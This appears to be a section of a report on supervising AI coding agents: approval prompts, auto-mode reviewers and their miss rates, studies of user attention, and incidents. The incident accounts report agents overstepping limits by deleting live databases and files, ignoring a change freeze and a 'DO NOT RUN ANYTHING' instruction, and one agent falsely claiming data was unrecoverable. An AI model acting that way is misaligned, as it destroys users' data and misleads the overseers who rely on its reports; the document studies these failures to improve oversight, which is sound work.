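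Most ways to make an agent ask for permission less often also let it do more. A common example is an "always allow" button, which approves the current command and every later one like it. Wang, Li and Tian point out that each click widens the agent's permissions and that users rarely narrow them again. In the database move, the administrator might click the button at step 7, when the AI first needs to run a command on the database. If that permission covers database commands in general, the AI can delete the old copy at step 15 without asking her.

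The most common approval requests also give people the least information. Products that request approval for a plan or a file change usually show all of it, but those that request approval for each command often show only a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because the user had turned on automatic approval (80 reports) or because the request was uninformative (31). One request was to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often automatic approval works well.

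Anthropic has since replaced step approval as the default for most Claude Code subscribers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement, which sorts actions into three groups. Reading and searching go ahead, along with most actions the user has specifically allowed. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them afterwards. A second model checks everything else, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decisions. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over the decisions.

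In Anthropic's tests, the second model blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. It might similarly treat "finish the move tonight" as permission to delete the old database. Anthropic still advises people to review actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems, which would include the database move.

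### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to take a single action, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to object to. A user who objects to 3% of individual decisions, and rejects any plan containing at least one of them, would reject about 39% of plans with 16 independent decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶). The gap could therefore arise without any difference in attention. Some rejections may also just be requests for a change. Even so, users are much more likely to redirect the agent when they see a plan than a command.

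By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run some commands without asking permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. People approved nearly all of the remaining requests, even though such rules should remove the routine requests first and leave the doubtful ones.

### What changes with experience

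Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the length of a turn as its main measure of autonomy in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Turn length is a rough measure, because a faster model does the same work in less time. But the cutoff didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of the rise.

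People also supervised differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often, from 5% of turns to about 9% over a similar range of experience. Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action.

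There are other possible explanations for these figures. People who disliked the agent probably left long before their 750th session, so the experienced group contains mostly satisfied users. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People also interrupt for reasons other than to correct the agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves.

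Interrupting also works only if the person is quick enough. An administrator who watches the AI delete the old database can stop only the steps that follow.

In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that is roughly right, an agent that stopped before every irreversible step would stop about once in 125 actions, far less often than under step approval. The estimate comes from a model that classified each action in isolation, and the share could be much higher in a job like the database move.

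Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that the autonomy they gave agents varied more between developers than between activities. Under Horvitz's rule, the threshold for asking should change with the stakes of each action, so someone who keeps one setting for everything isn't following it.

### Inattention or well-placed trust

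A high approval rate doesn't show whether users read the requests they approve. If one request in 100 is harmful, an attentive user should approve 99% of requests, and a user who clicks without reading will approve 100%. Someone who approves 97% may have refused the harmful request and two harmless ones, or three harmless ones. Only someone who knows which requests were harmful can tell these cases apart.

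Anthropic tested how well people supervise agents by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

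That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who had answered 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. They were also working on someone else's code, so nothing of their own was at risk. Yan's participants caught far more when they had to approve every action, but answering requests was their whole task, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Anthropic's test was closer to ordinary use because the requests interrupted other work and only one was dangerous.

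Evidence from outside the company supports the same conclusion. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed people who review pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in reviewers' early reviews to 36.8% in their late ones, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. The agents' proposals hadn't become smaller, and approval of proposals from people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than well-founded trust does. Even in their late reviews, though, reviewers approved well under half of the agents' proposals.

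In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, gave such approvals more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they used agents more.

Reviewing code carefully while approving commands with little scrutiny can be a sensible use of limited attention. But although programmers can test code and restore an earlier version, the code may not show that a command deleted something or that the agent read a file it shouldn't have. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were that they wanted agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

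The best evidence that people leave agents uninterrupted out of trust, rather than inattention, is how they respond after the agent has acted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they rejected or corrected its work or reported a failure. These frequent objections show that they were still paying attention.

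Developers may be less attentive when the agent writes nearly all the code. In sessions where it wrote more than 99% of the committed code (code saved to the project), they kept 65% of its output, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say this could mean that the code was better or that developers checked it less. Code from these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code that people wrote themselves, which makes better code a less likely explanation.

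The evidence suggests that people give most of their attention to plans and results, and little to individual commands. This works well for files they can restore, but badly for the deletion at step 15, which the administrator sees as just another command.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that programming knowledge helped people repair silent faults, but frequent use of agents didn't. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, also finds that knowledge of the task matters. Sessions succeeded, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice and 28% to 33% of the time when the user seemed to have intermediate or greater expertise. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a smooth session could have made the user look more expert.

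Logs show that a person approved a request, but not whether they read it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. It argues that a product shouldn't treat these approvals as proof that the user wants the same decision made automatically next time.

Users also choose their own settings, which undermines comparisons between those settings. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. But people may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises. Anthropic also published these numbers to justify a change to its product. The independent studies make the general picture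 more believable, but they can't confirm the 97% figure.

### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also reduce the need for supervision by asking questions at the right moment. In the autonomy study, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action.

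Baumann and colleagues report less encouraging results. In their logs, agents rarely stopped to ask questions, even though some turns lasted almost an hour. The difference may come from the kind of developer who publishes logs, or from how each team decided what counted as a question. It isn't mainly due to the product, since about 69% of the data came from Claude Code.

Neither study shows whether the agents asked the right questions. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that features such as plan mode affect the count.

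### Too long to watch, too short to leave

Experienced users who supervise agents by watching them need to be able to follow what they see. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who used agents daily at a large technology company. The agents often worked for a few minutes at a time, and nobody could predict how long a wait would be. Ten of the 12 participants often watched, hoping to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the running record of the agent's work impossible to follow, and one said of an agent, "I basically trust it."

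Leaving while the agent worked also caused problems. Eleven people switched to other work, seven mentioned their phones or social media, and some were away longer than they intended. Those who left had to keep checking whether the agent had finished or needed something.

Pu and colleagues then built a side panel that picked out decisions the agent had made without instructions and suggested things to consider next. Sixteen people tried it while making videos or simple web tools, with waits of a little over a minute. They spent 13% of the waiting time in other browser tabs when they had the panel, compared with 35% when they didn't. Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One of them realised that the agent was building the wrong game and intervened.

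The panel doubled the median rating for mental demand from 2.5 to 5 out of 7, partly because people had to relate each suggestion to what the agent was doing. The sessions lasted about an hour, and several people mentioned the novelty, so they might ignore the panel after a month. But the panel can reveal decisions that come up only after a person has approved a plan.

### Whole tasks or small pieces

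*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers in those sessions rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went.

In the sessions that Anthropic studied for its report on expertise, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to about ten actions. Apparent novices got about five actions per message and experts about 12. People therefore usually let the agent take a batch of actions and then review them, which falls between a complete plan and step-by-step guidance.

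People also ask for advice in pieces. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,124 conversations in which 146 people used an AI to plan a trip, a meal, a gift or how to learn a skill. It compared these with 1,856 conversations in which a language model played the user. People more often built up the plan over several requests, while simulated users more often asked for everything at once. The exceptions were choosing gifts, where simulated users didn't favour complete requests, and learning a skill, where people didn't favour small ones, perhaps because they knew too little about the skill to ask about its parts.

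Nobody carried out a step between messages, so this isn't quite a preference for step-by-step guidance. In 94% of the human conversations, the person also covered the whole subject broadly before going into detail. People seem to want an overview early, even when they don't ask for the finished plan in their first message.

### What simulated users get wrong

Researchers often use simulated users to test AI advisors, but the simulated users in this comparison wrote about 178 tokens per message, compared with 37 for people. A test that relies on them would probably favour complete plans, since the AI gets most of the facts before it has to answer. It would also reveal little about whether the AI can draw out a fact that a real person forgets to mention. Laban and colleagues had their simulated user reveal one fact at a time, which avoided the first problem but not the second.

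Simulated users are also far more agreeable than real people. They gave purely positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25% for people, and promised to follow the advice in 95.6%, compared with 13.6%. People usually gave no feedback at all. A simulated user like this would be a poor substitute for the administrator at a checkpoint, because it would probably approve the deletion.

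All the simulated users ran on OpenAI's GPT models from 2025 or earlier, and simulated users running on newer models may behave more like people. Developers can also base simulated users on real behaviour. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions and includes a user study of when real people correct, interrupt or redirect the agent. A simulated administrator based on recorded behaviour would refuse at least sometimes.

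## Incidents in which nobody checked between steps

Logs show how readily people approve an agent's actions, but they seldom show what happens when one of those actions destroys something. Those details come from the people who lost data, the companies whose products they were using, and the press.

Such accounts help explain how a failure happened, because the person affected usually knows what they asked for and can often quote the command that did the damage. They don't show how common these failures are, because people write about the session in which an agent deleted their database, but rarely about the hundreds in which it didn't, or about a bad command they refused. They also can't prove that step approval would have prevented the damage, since most testers in Anthropic's test let a clearly dangerous command through even when the agent asked them first.

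### A freeze that existed only in the conversation

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for software entrepreneurs, with an AI agent made by Replit. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only a request in the conversation. The agent could still write to the live database, and according to SaaStr, Replit's software had no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the development and live versions of his app used the same database.

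According to Fortune (2025), the agent explained that it had panicked after some database queries came back empty and had run commands without permission. It also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may be why it got this wrong.

The model's explanation for the deletion is also weak evidence. A model asked why it did something writes a plausible answer, but it may have no reliable access to what caused the action.

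The last useful checkpoint was after the queries returned empty results and before the agent ran its next command. If the agent had stopped there to report that the tables looked empty, Lemkin could have checked them himself. Reviewing a plan in advance wouldn't have helped, because the plan during the freeze was to change nothing.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised a refund and an investigation. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and started work on a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed both changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the stronger remedy, because it still works when the agent doesn't follow an instruction.

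Lemkin told Fortune that the same things would have happened even if he had known then what he learned later, but that he would have challenged the agent's claims about the damage. If an AI has a password that allows deletion, an administrator who types "don't delete anything yet" is no better protected than Lemkin was.

### A key in an unrelated file

The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, began with a task that didn't involve live data. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, this is what the agent did next:

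1. It ran into a set of credentials that didn't match.
2. It chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for a token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single command, which deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

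The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he had no idea it could delete a volume. He claims that every Railway token had full access. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the company's process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

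Approving a plan beforehand wouldn't have caught any of this. A plan for routine work on a test system wouldn't list a token in some other file, or a deletion the agent decided on only after hitting a problem. Rahman and colleagues saw the same pattern in the agent that ran out of disk space. Written rules didn't help either. Crane says both Cursor's instructions and his own project's rules told the agent to avoid destructive commands.

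The last useful checkpoint was just before the command ran. Someone reviewing the command would have seen the word "volumeDelete" and a long identifier, but nothing to show that the volume held live data. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, and a hurried reviewer could have guessed the same. Still, a reviewer who wasn't expecting a deletion would have had a good reason to refuse.

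Published accounts disagree about how much PocketOS lost. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at car rental firms that no longer had records of them, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Railway restored the database from off-site disaster backups. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway confirmed the recovery, which took about 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in touch.

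Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. However, The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says a three-month gap remained, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records significant data loss. That three-month gap matches the one in Crane's first statement, which he wrote before the recovery. The later accounts of the recovery are more believable, especially since Crane had been publicly criticising Railway and had little reason to exaggerate its success.

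Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and argued that instructions to a model are only advice unless other software enforces them. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. But the company also changed its system so that deletions by software can be undone for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already could be. Crane told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day, but had thought he was protected.

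As far as the accounts show, the Replit agent and the PocketOS agent both reacted to an unexpected result by choosing a new action, as an agent does when it works one step at a time. Neither was carrying out a complete plan, and in both cases no person checked the unexpected result before the agent acted on it.

### A clean-up script that followed the links

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from his working project in 103 seconds. He was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), he had told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy.

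*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed the junctions into the live project and deleted the files there. It deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

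This agent seems to have been trying to do what the developer asked. "Delete the old mirror and build a new one" is a sensible step that most plan reviews would have approved, and a request to run a clean-up script would also have looked routine. But the script was in effect a complete plan for 55,550 deletions, with no point along the way for deciding whether to continue.

The last useful time to check was after the agent wrote the script and before it ran the script. Reading the code would have helped only someone who remembered the junctions and knew how the script would treat them. A dry run, which lists what a command would delete without deleting it, would have been easier to judge. If the dry run had followed the junctions as the script did, it would have listed more than seven times as many files as the mirror contained.

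The agent reported the damage itself in a message that began "Craig, stop and read this", but the script had already finished. An experienced user watching it run would have had less than two minutes to notice the problem and interrupt, while losing several hundred files every second.

The script also reached the folder where Git, a program that records versions of files, kept the project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted he had no up-to-date copy on another machine, and most people who replied to him on Reddit blamed him for that.

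TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* notes that the developer's post is no longer online, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the loss, so the case rests on the developer's word. But other programmers could test his explanation by making a folder with junctions in it and running a similar script.

### Advice that nobody checked

People who carry out an AI's advice themselves can also continue for a long time before anyone checks it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he began to hallucinate. Doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, and he recovered after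 about three weeks in hospital.

The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't tell what he had asked or whether ChatGPT's answer had included a warning. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can be a reasonable substitute in a cleaning product, so one question about the purpose might have prevented the harm.

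The man also had three months to find out that something was wrong. He later told the doctors about symptoms such as fatigue and poor sleep, which fit bromide poisoning. If he had discussed them with an advisor that had been told about his new diet, he or the advisor might have made the connection. But a chatbot that gives one answer gets no information about the result unless the person comes back.

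The BBC's *The perils of letting AI plan your next trip* (2025) describes a couple who used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike on Mount Misen in Japan. According to the plan, the last cable car down left at 5.30 pm, but the cable car had already closed when they wanted to descend, and they were stuck at the top. They could have caught the mistake by checking the operator's timetable before they climbed. Getting the plan one step at a time wouldn't have helped by itself, because nothing that happened on the way up would have revealed the wrong time.

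The same article includes a case in which someone did see the plan in time to catch the mistake. A guide in Peru met two tourists preparing to hike alone to a canyon that doesn't exist. They showed him where they meant to go, so he was able to recognise that there was no such place before they were in the mountains.

### A lost television season

In October 2026, the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, was lost a month before the premiere. It represented hundreds of days of work. Early reports blamed an AI agent, though the loss may have had nothing to do with one. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, wrote that a production company had given an agent access to the server holding the edit and that the agent had deleted it. Örn (2026) summarises the claim in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*.

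The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about an AI. After an investigation, it blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Priestley (2026) reports the broadcaster's denial in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. Both sides agree that the edit is gone. A backup had failed, so editors have to cut the whole season again from the raw footage, which survived. The season will now premiere in 2027, according to Prada (2026) in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*.

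Both explanations could be true, since giving an agent too much access is a human error. But no public account describes the agent's task, its instructions or the command that deleted the edit. Without those details, it is impossible to say where a checkpoint would have helped, or whether an agent was involved at all.

Some accusations against agents are wrong. One developer reported that Claude Code kept wiping his recent changes, then found that a tool he had built himself was resetting the folder at regular intervals. Someone counting incidents from headlines could easily have included both his case and the television season. Such counts can help identify cases to investigate, but they don't measure how often agents destroy data.

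### Approvals that failed, and one that may have worked

Some people have lost data even though they had a chance to say no. In *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a Cursor user reports that the agent explained a problem, offered to fix it and, once the user approved, deleted about 128 GB from the main drive, including nearly everything on the desktop. According to the agent, it had been trying to remove one leftover folder but got the quotation marks in the command wrong, so the computer misread the folder's location.

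The user approved the fix as the agent had described it, and that description may have been sound. The fault was bad punctuation in one command the agent typed. If the user had been asked to approve each step, they would have seen that command, but they would still have had to notice the error. Software that refused to delete anything outside the project would have been more reliable.

A stop can also fail because the software doesn't enforce it. Crane cites a December 2025 case involving Cursor's plan mode, which Cursor says restricts the agent to reading until the user approves. The user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. It deleted files and shut down running programs. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in how plan mode enforced its limits.

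Examples of a checkpoint preventing a loss are harder to find, because when a checkpoint works there is usually nothing to report. The best candidate involves an agent built into Railway's website. Abdelwahab says that destructive changes prepared by this agent take effect only after the user has reviewed them. In May 2026, a customer with no backup asked the agent about a crashed database and then thought it had wiped the data. The customer's screenshots showed that the agent had proposed removing the old volume and creating a new one, but both changes were labelled "Discarded", so the data should still have been on the original volume.

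Railway's automated support service drew that conclusion from the screenshots, so it doesn't prove that the data survived. The customer also hadn't understood that the changes were only proposals. A review screen that leaves people unsure whether a deletion has happened could lead them to approve one by mistake.

Another Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported a worse outcome in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*. The customer asked the agent to analyse a connection error and said that it deleted the disk holding the data and left an empty one. The customer later marked the case as solved without saying how. The cause could be a failure of the review or another misunderstanding of it.

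### Where the backups were

In these cases, whether people got their data back depended mostly on copies that the agent couldn't reach.

| Case | Last point at which a check could have helped | What people could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | After the empty queries, before the next command | The data, through a recovery that the agent had called impossible |
| PocketOS | Before the command to delete the volume | The data, from Railway's backups at another site |
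| 48,218 files | Before the clean-up script ran | Nothing from Git's local history, and there was no current copy elsewhere |
| 128 GB | Before the badly typed command ran | The user had backups |
| Television season | Unknown | The raw footage, but not the edit |

PocketOS and the developer with the mirror both had what looked like a backup, but PocketOS kept its database copies in the volume that the agent deleted, and the developer kept his project's history in a folder inside the project. A copy protects against an agent only if the agent's permissions don't extend to it. In the database move, the old database is a backup only if nothing in steps 1 to 14 can damage it.

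People also need to know that a backup exists. Lemkin nearly believed the agent's claim that his data was gone. Crane spent a day rebuilding bookings by hand while Railway held a complete copy, partly because the deletion had made his backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Before the move begins, the administrator should learn how to restore the old database from a source other than the AI. The administrator should also test restoring the backup, because TV4's backup failed.

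Correcting a mistake later doesn't always undo the harm it has already caused. PocketOS's data was restored, but its customers had still gone a Saturday without bookings, and the man with bromide poisoning had already become ill.

### Permissions, confirmations and delays

Limited permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. If the token in PocketOS's files had allowed changes only to web addresses, the agent's command would have failed, whatever the agent had guessed about the volume. Replit's separation of databases works the same way. For the database move, the administrator could give the AI an account that can create tables and copy data but can't delete anything. Step 15 would then need her own password, so there would be a checkpoint even if the AI didn't recognise that the action was dangerous.

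Setting the limits correctly is difficult. Railway already had narrower tokens when Crane created his. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, but Antipov points out that on Windows the built-in version requires WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows. People also loosen limits that get in their way. In *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, one participant complains that almost everything still needs manual confirmation despite Cursor's list of permitted commands, and asks how to block only certain commands while using the "Run Everything" setting.

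Crane makes a narrower demand, that destructive commands require a confirmation step an agent can't complete, such as typing the volume's name or replying to a text message. Typing the name also requires the person to find out which volume it is. At PocketOS, that could have corrected the guess that the deletion would affect only the test system. The earlier calculation for irreversible steps also supports a check before deletion.

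Confirmation wouldn't save the delivery notes if the administrator didn't yet know about the damage. Railway's 48-hour delay could, because it leaves time to notice the harm after everyone has agreed to the deletion. The delay would have been ample for PocketOS, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. If the administrator deleted the old database on a Sunday, the warehouse would open on Monday and she would still have until Tuesday to reverse the deletion.

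But the delay covers only some ways of deleting data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, had accidentally run a command that erases tables from inside a database but leaves the volume in place. The customer pointed to the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help, but was told that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups, because the safeguards that saved PocketOS didn't apply. Whether the administrator could undo step 15 would therefore depend on which command the AI used, which a plan saying "delete the old copy" leaves out.

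## Responsibility for a plan approved in advance

The people involved in the deletion at PocketOS disagreed about who was to blame. An approved plan may help settle such disputes because it records that a particular person accepted particular steps, but how much it helps depends on what that person could have known when they approved it.

"Responsible" can mean several things. An accountable person has to explain what happened, a person at fault should have acted differently, and a liable person or company has to pay. The database move is the administrator's job, so she may be accountable for all of it without being at fault for the garbled delivery notes.

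### What an approval settles

A complete plan gives an organisation a single document to approve and to judge the work against. If the administrator approves all 20 steps in advance, her manager can read exactly what she accepted, and an investigator can later compare the log with the plan. If the AI used a password from an unrelated project and the plan didn't mention it, the fault lies in how the AI carried out the work. If the AI faithfully followed a bad plan, the investigator has to look at whoever wrote and approved it.

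Step-by-step guidance leaves a record that is harder to judge, because it contains 20 small decisions and no approval of the overall course. In the version of the move that switched servers on a Friday and deleted the old copy on the Sunday, each approval was defensible, but nobody approved a trial period that included no working days.

Several people can also review a written plan before anyone acts on it. A database specialist can check the copying at step 8, and the warehouse manager can check the dates. An administrator who gets one step at a time, with the AI waiting for her answer, will rarely consult either of them.

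The reply is that approving a plan you can't evaluate shifts the blame to you without giving you more control. This is worth taking seriously because participants in the experiment by He and colleagues judged plans no better than if they had trusted every one, and agents often depart from the plans they state.

Suppose the company disciplines the administrator for signing a plan whose eighth step ruined the notes. To show that she was at fault, it has to show that she could have done better. She must have had a reason to ask how the databases store accented letters, either from the plan or from elsewhere, as well as time to ask and a realistic chance to refuse. If step 8 read "copy the customer table" and her manager had already announced the date, her approval is very weak evidence that she was at fault.

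The deletion is different because it was stated plainly in the plan, and she didn't need to know anything about character encoding to ask whether it could wait a month. It seems fair to hold her partly at fault for the deletion. So both arguments are sound, but they apply to different steps of the plan. Approving a plan can make someone answerable for what a person with their knowledge could see in it.

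Approval given in advance can't cover details that the AI settles later, and developers expect many of these. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents as filling in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the effects of their actions.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this kind of misplaced blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, which protects the system and its makers.

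One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the operators' training, their written procedures and the design of the control room, although it was easy to blame the accident on operator error alone.

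The operators did make mistakes. Elish worries that blame falls on the people closest to the failure, even though others decided what those people could see and do.

A progress display for the database move could have the same defect as the indicator. A green tick beside step 8 would show that the copying command had finished, but the administrator could easily think it meant the copy was good. If she then approved the deletion, the log would contain her name, the time and a column of ticks. That would look like strong evidence against her, though whoever decided what the tick meant had more influence on the outcome.

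Elish worked from a few well-known accidents, so her account shows that this can happen but not how often. A careless supervisor could also abuse the idea by claiming to be a crumple zone. A reasonable test is whether the person had information that pointed to the fault and a practical way to act on it. The administrator had neither, though she would have had both if the warehouse had already complained when she approved the deletion.

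### Whom people blame

The closest experiments on blame concern cars and doctors, but the researchers did not vary whether a person approved a whole plan, approved each step or only watched.

Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to assign blame for a pedestrian's death. In each story, two drivers shared control of the car. One drove and the other could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

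An administrator who watches the move and can stop it resembles the driver who can step in. If the AI garbles the notes and she fails to notice, both have made a mistake, and the result suggests that people would blame the AI less because of hers. Elish described something similar. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient with the makers of automated cars for this reason.

The experiment with doctors is closer to plan approval. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 US adults to read about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI, accepted or rejected it, and harmed the patient. Accepting the advice protected the doctor from blame when the AI had recommended standard care, but rejecting an unusual recommendation gave no similar protection.

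People therefore don't automatically blame someone for approving an AI's proposal. If the finding carries over, they would more readily forgive an administrator who approves an ordinary-looking runbook than one who changes it, even if her changes were sensible. That would discourage administrators from changing plans, when the value of plan approval depends on their willingness to object.

These judgements were about invented cases, and they show how people assign blame rather than who deserves it. A direct test would tell all participants the same story of lost data and vary only what the administrator had approved. Participants would probably blame her most if she had approved each step, because she would have allowed the specific command that did the damage, even if she knew no more about the delivery notes than someone who had approved the plan.

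### What developers tell their models

Developers' written rules also divide up responsibility by setting out which decisions an AI should leave to a person. OpenAI's (2025) rules on autonomy require its models to stay within the agreed scope even when stepping outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If a model can't finish the task within that scope, it must tell the user and ask for a wider one. The same limits apply to any other agents it hands work to. Every scope must also have a shutdown timer, and when the timer runs out, the model stops until someone confirms a new scope.

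If the user approves limits instead of steps, the AI can change its plan in response to results, and it is still clear that anything outside the limits wasn't the user's decision.

However, the timer can cause trouble if it runs out partway through step 12, when stopping is unsafe. The 2025 text partly covers this by telling the model to prepare for sudden shutdown before irreversible actions, for example by writing down how to reverse them. But the switch at step 12 is reversible, so a sensible agent would also need to avoid starting it just before the timer runs out.

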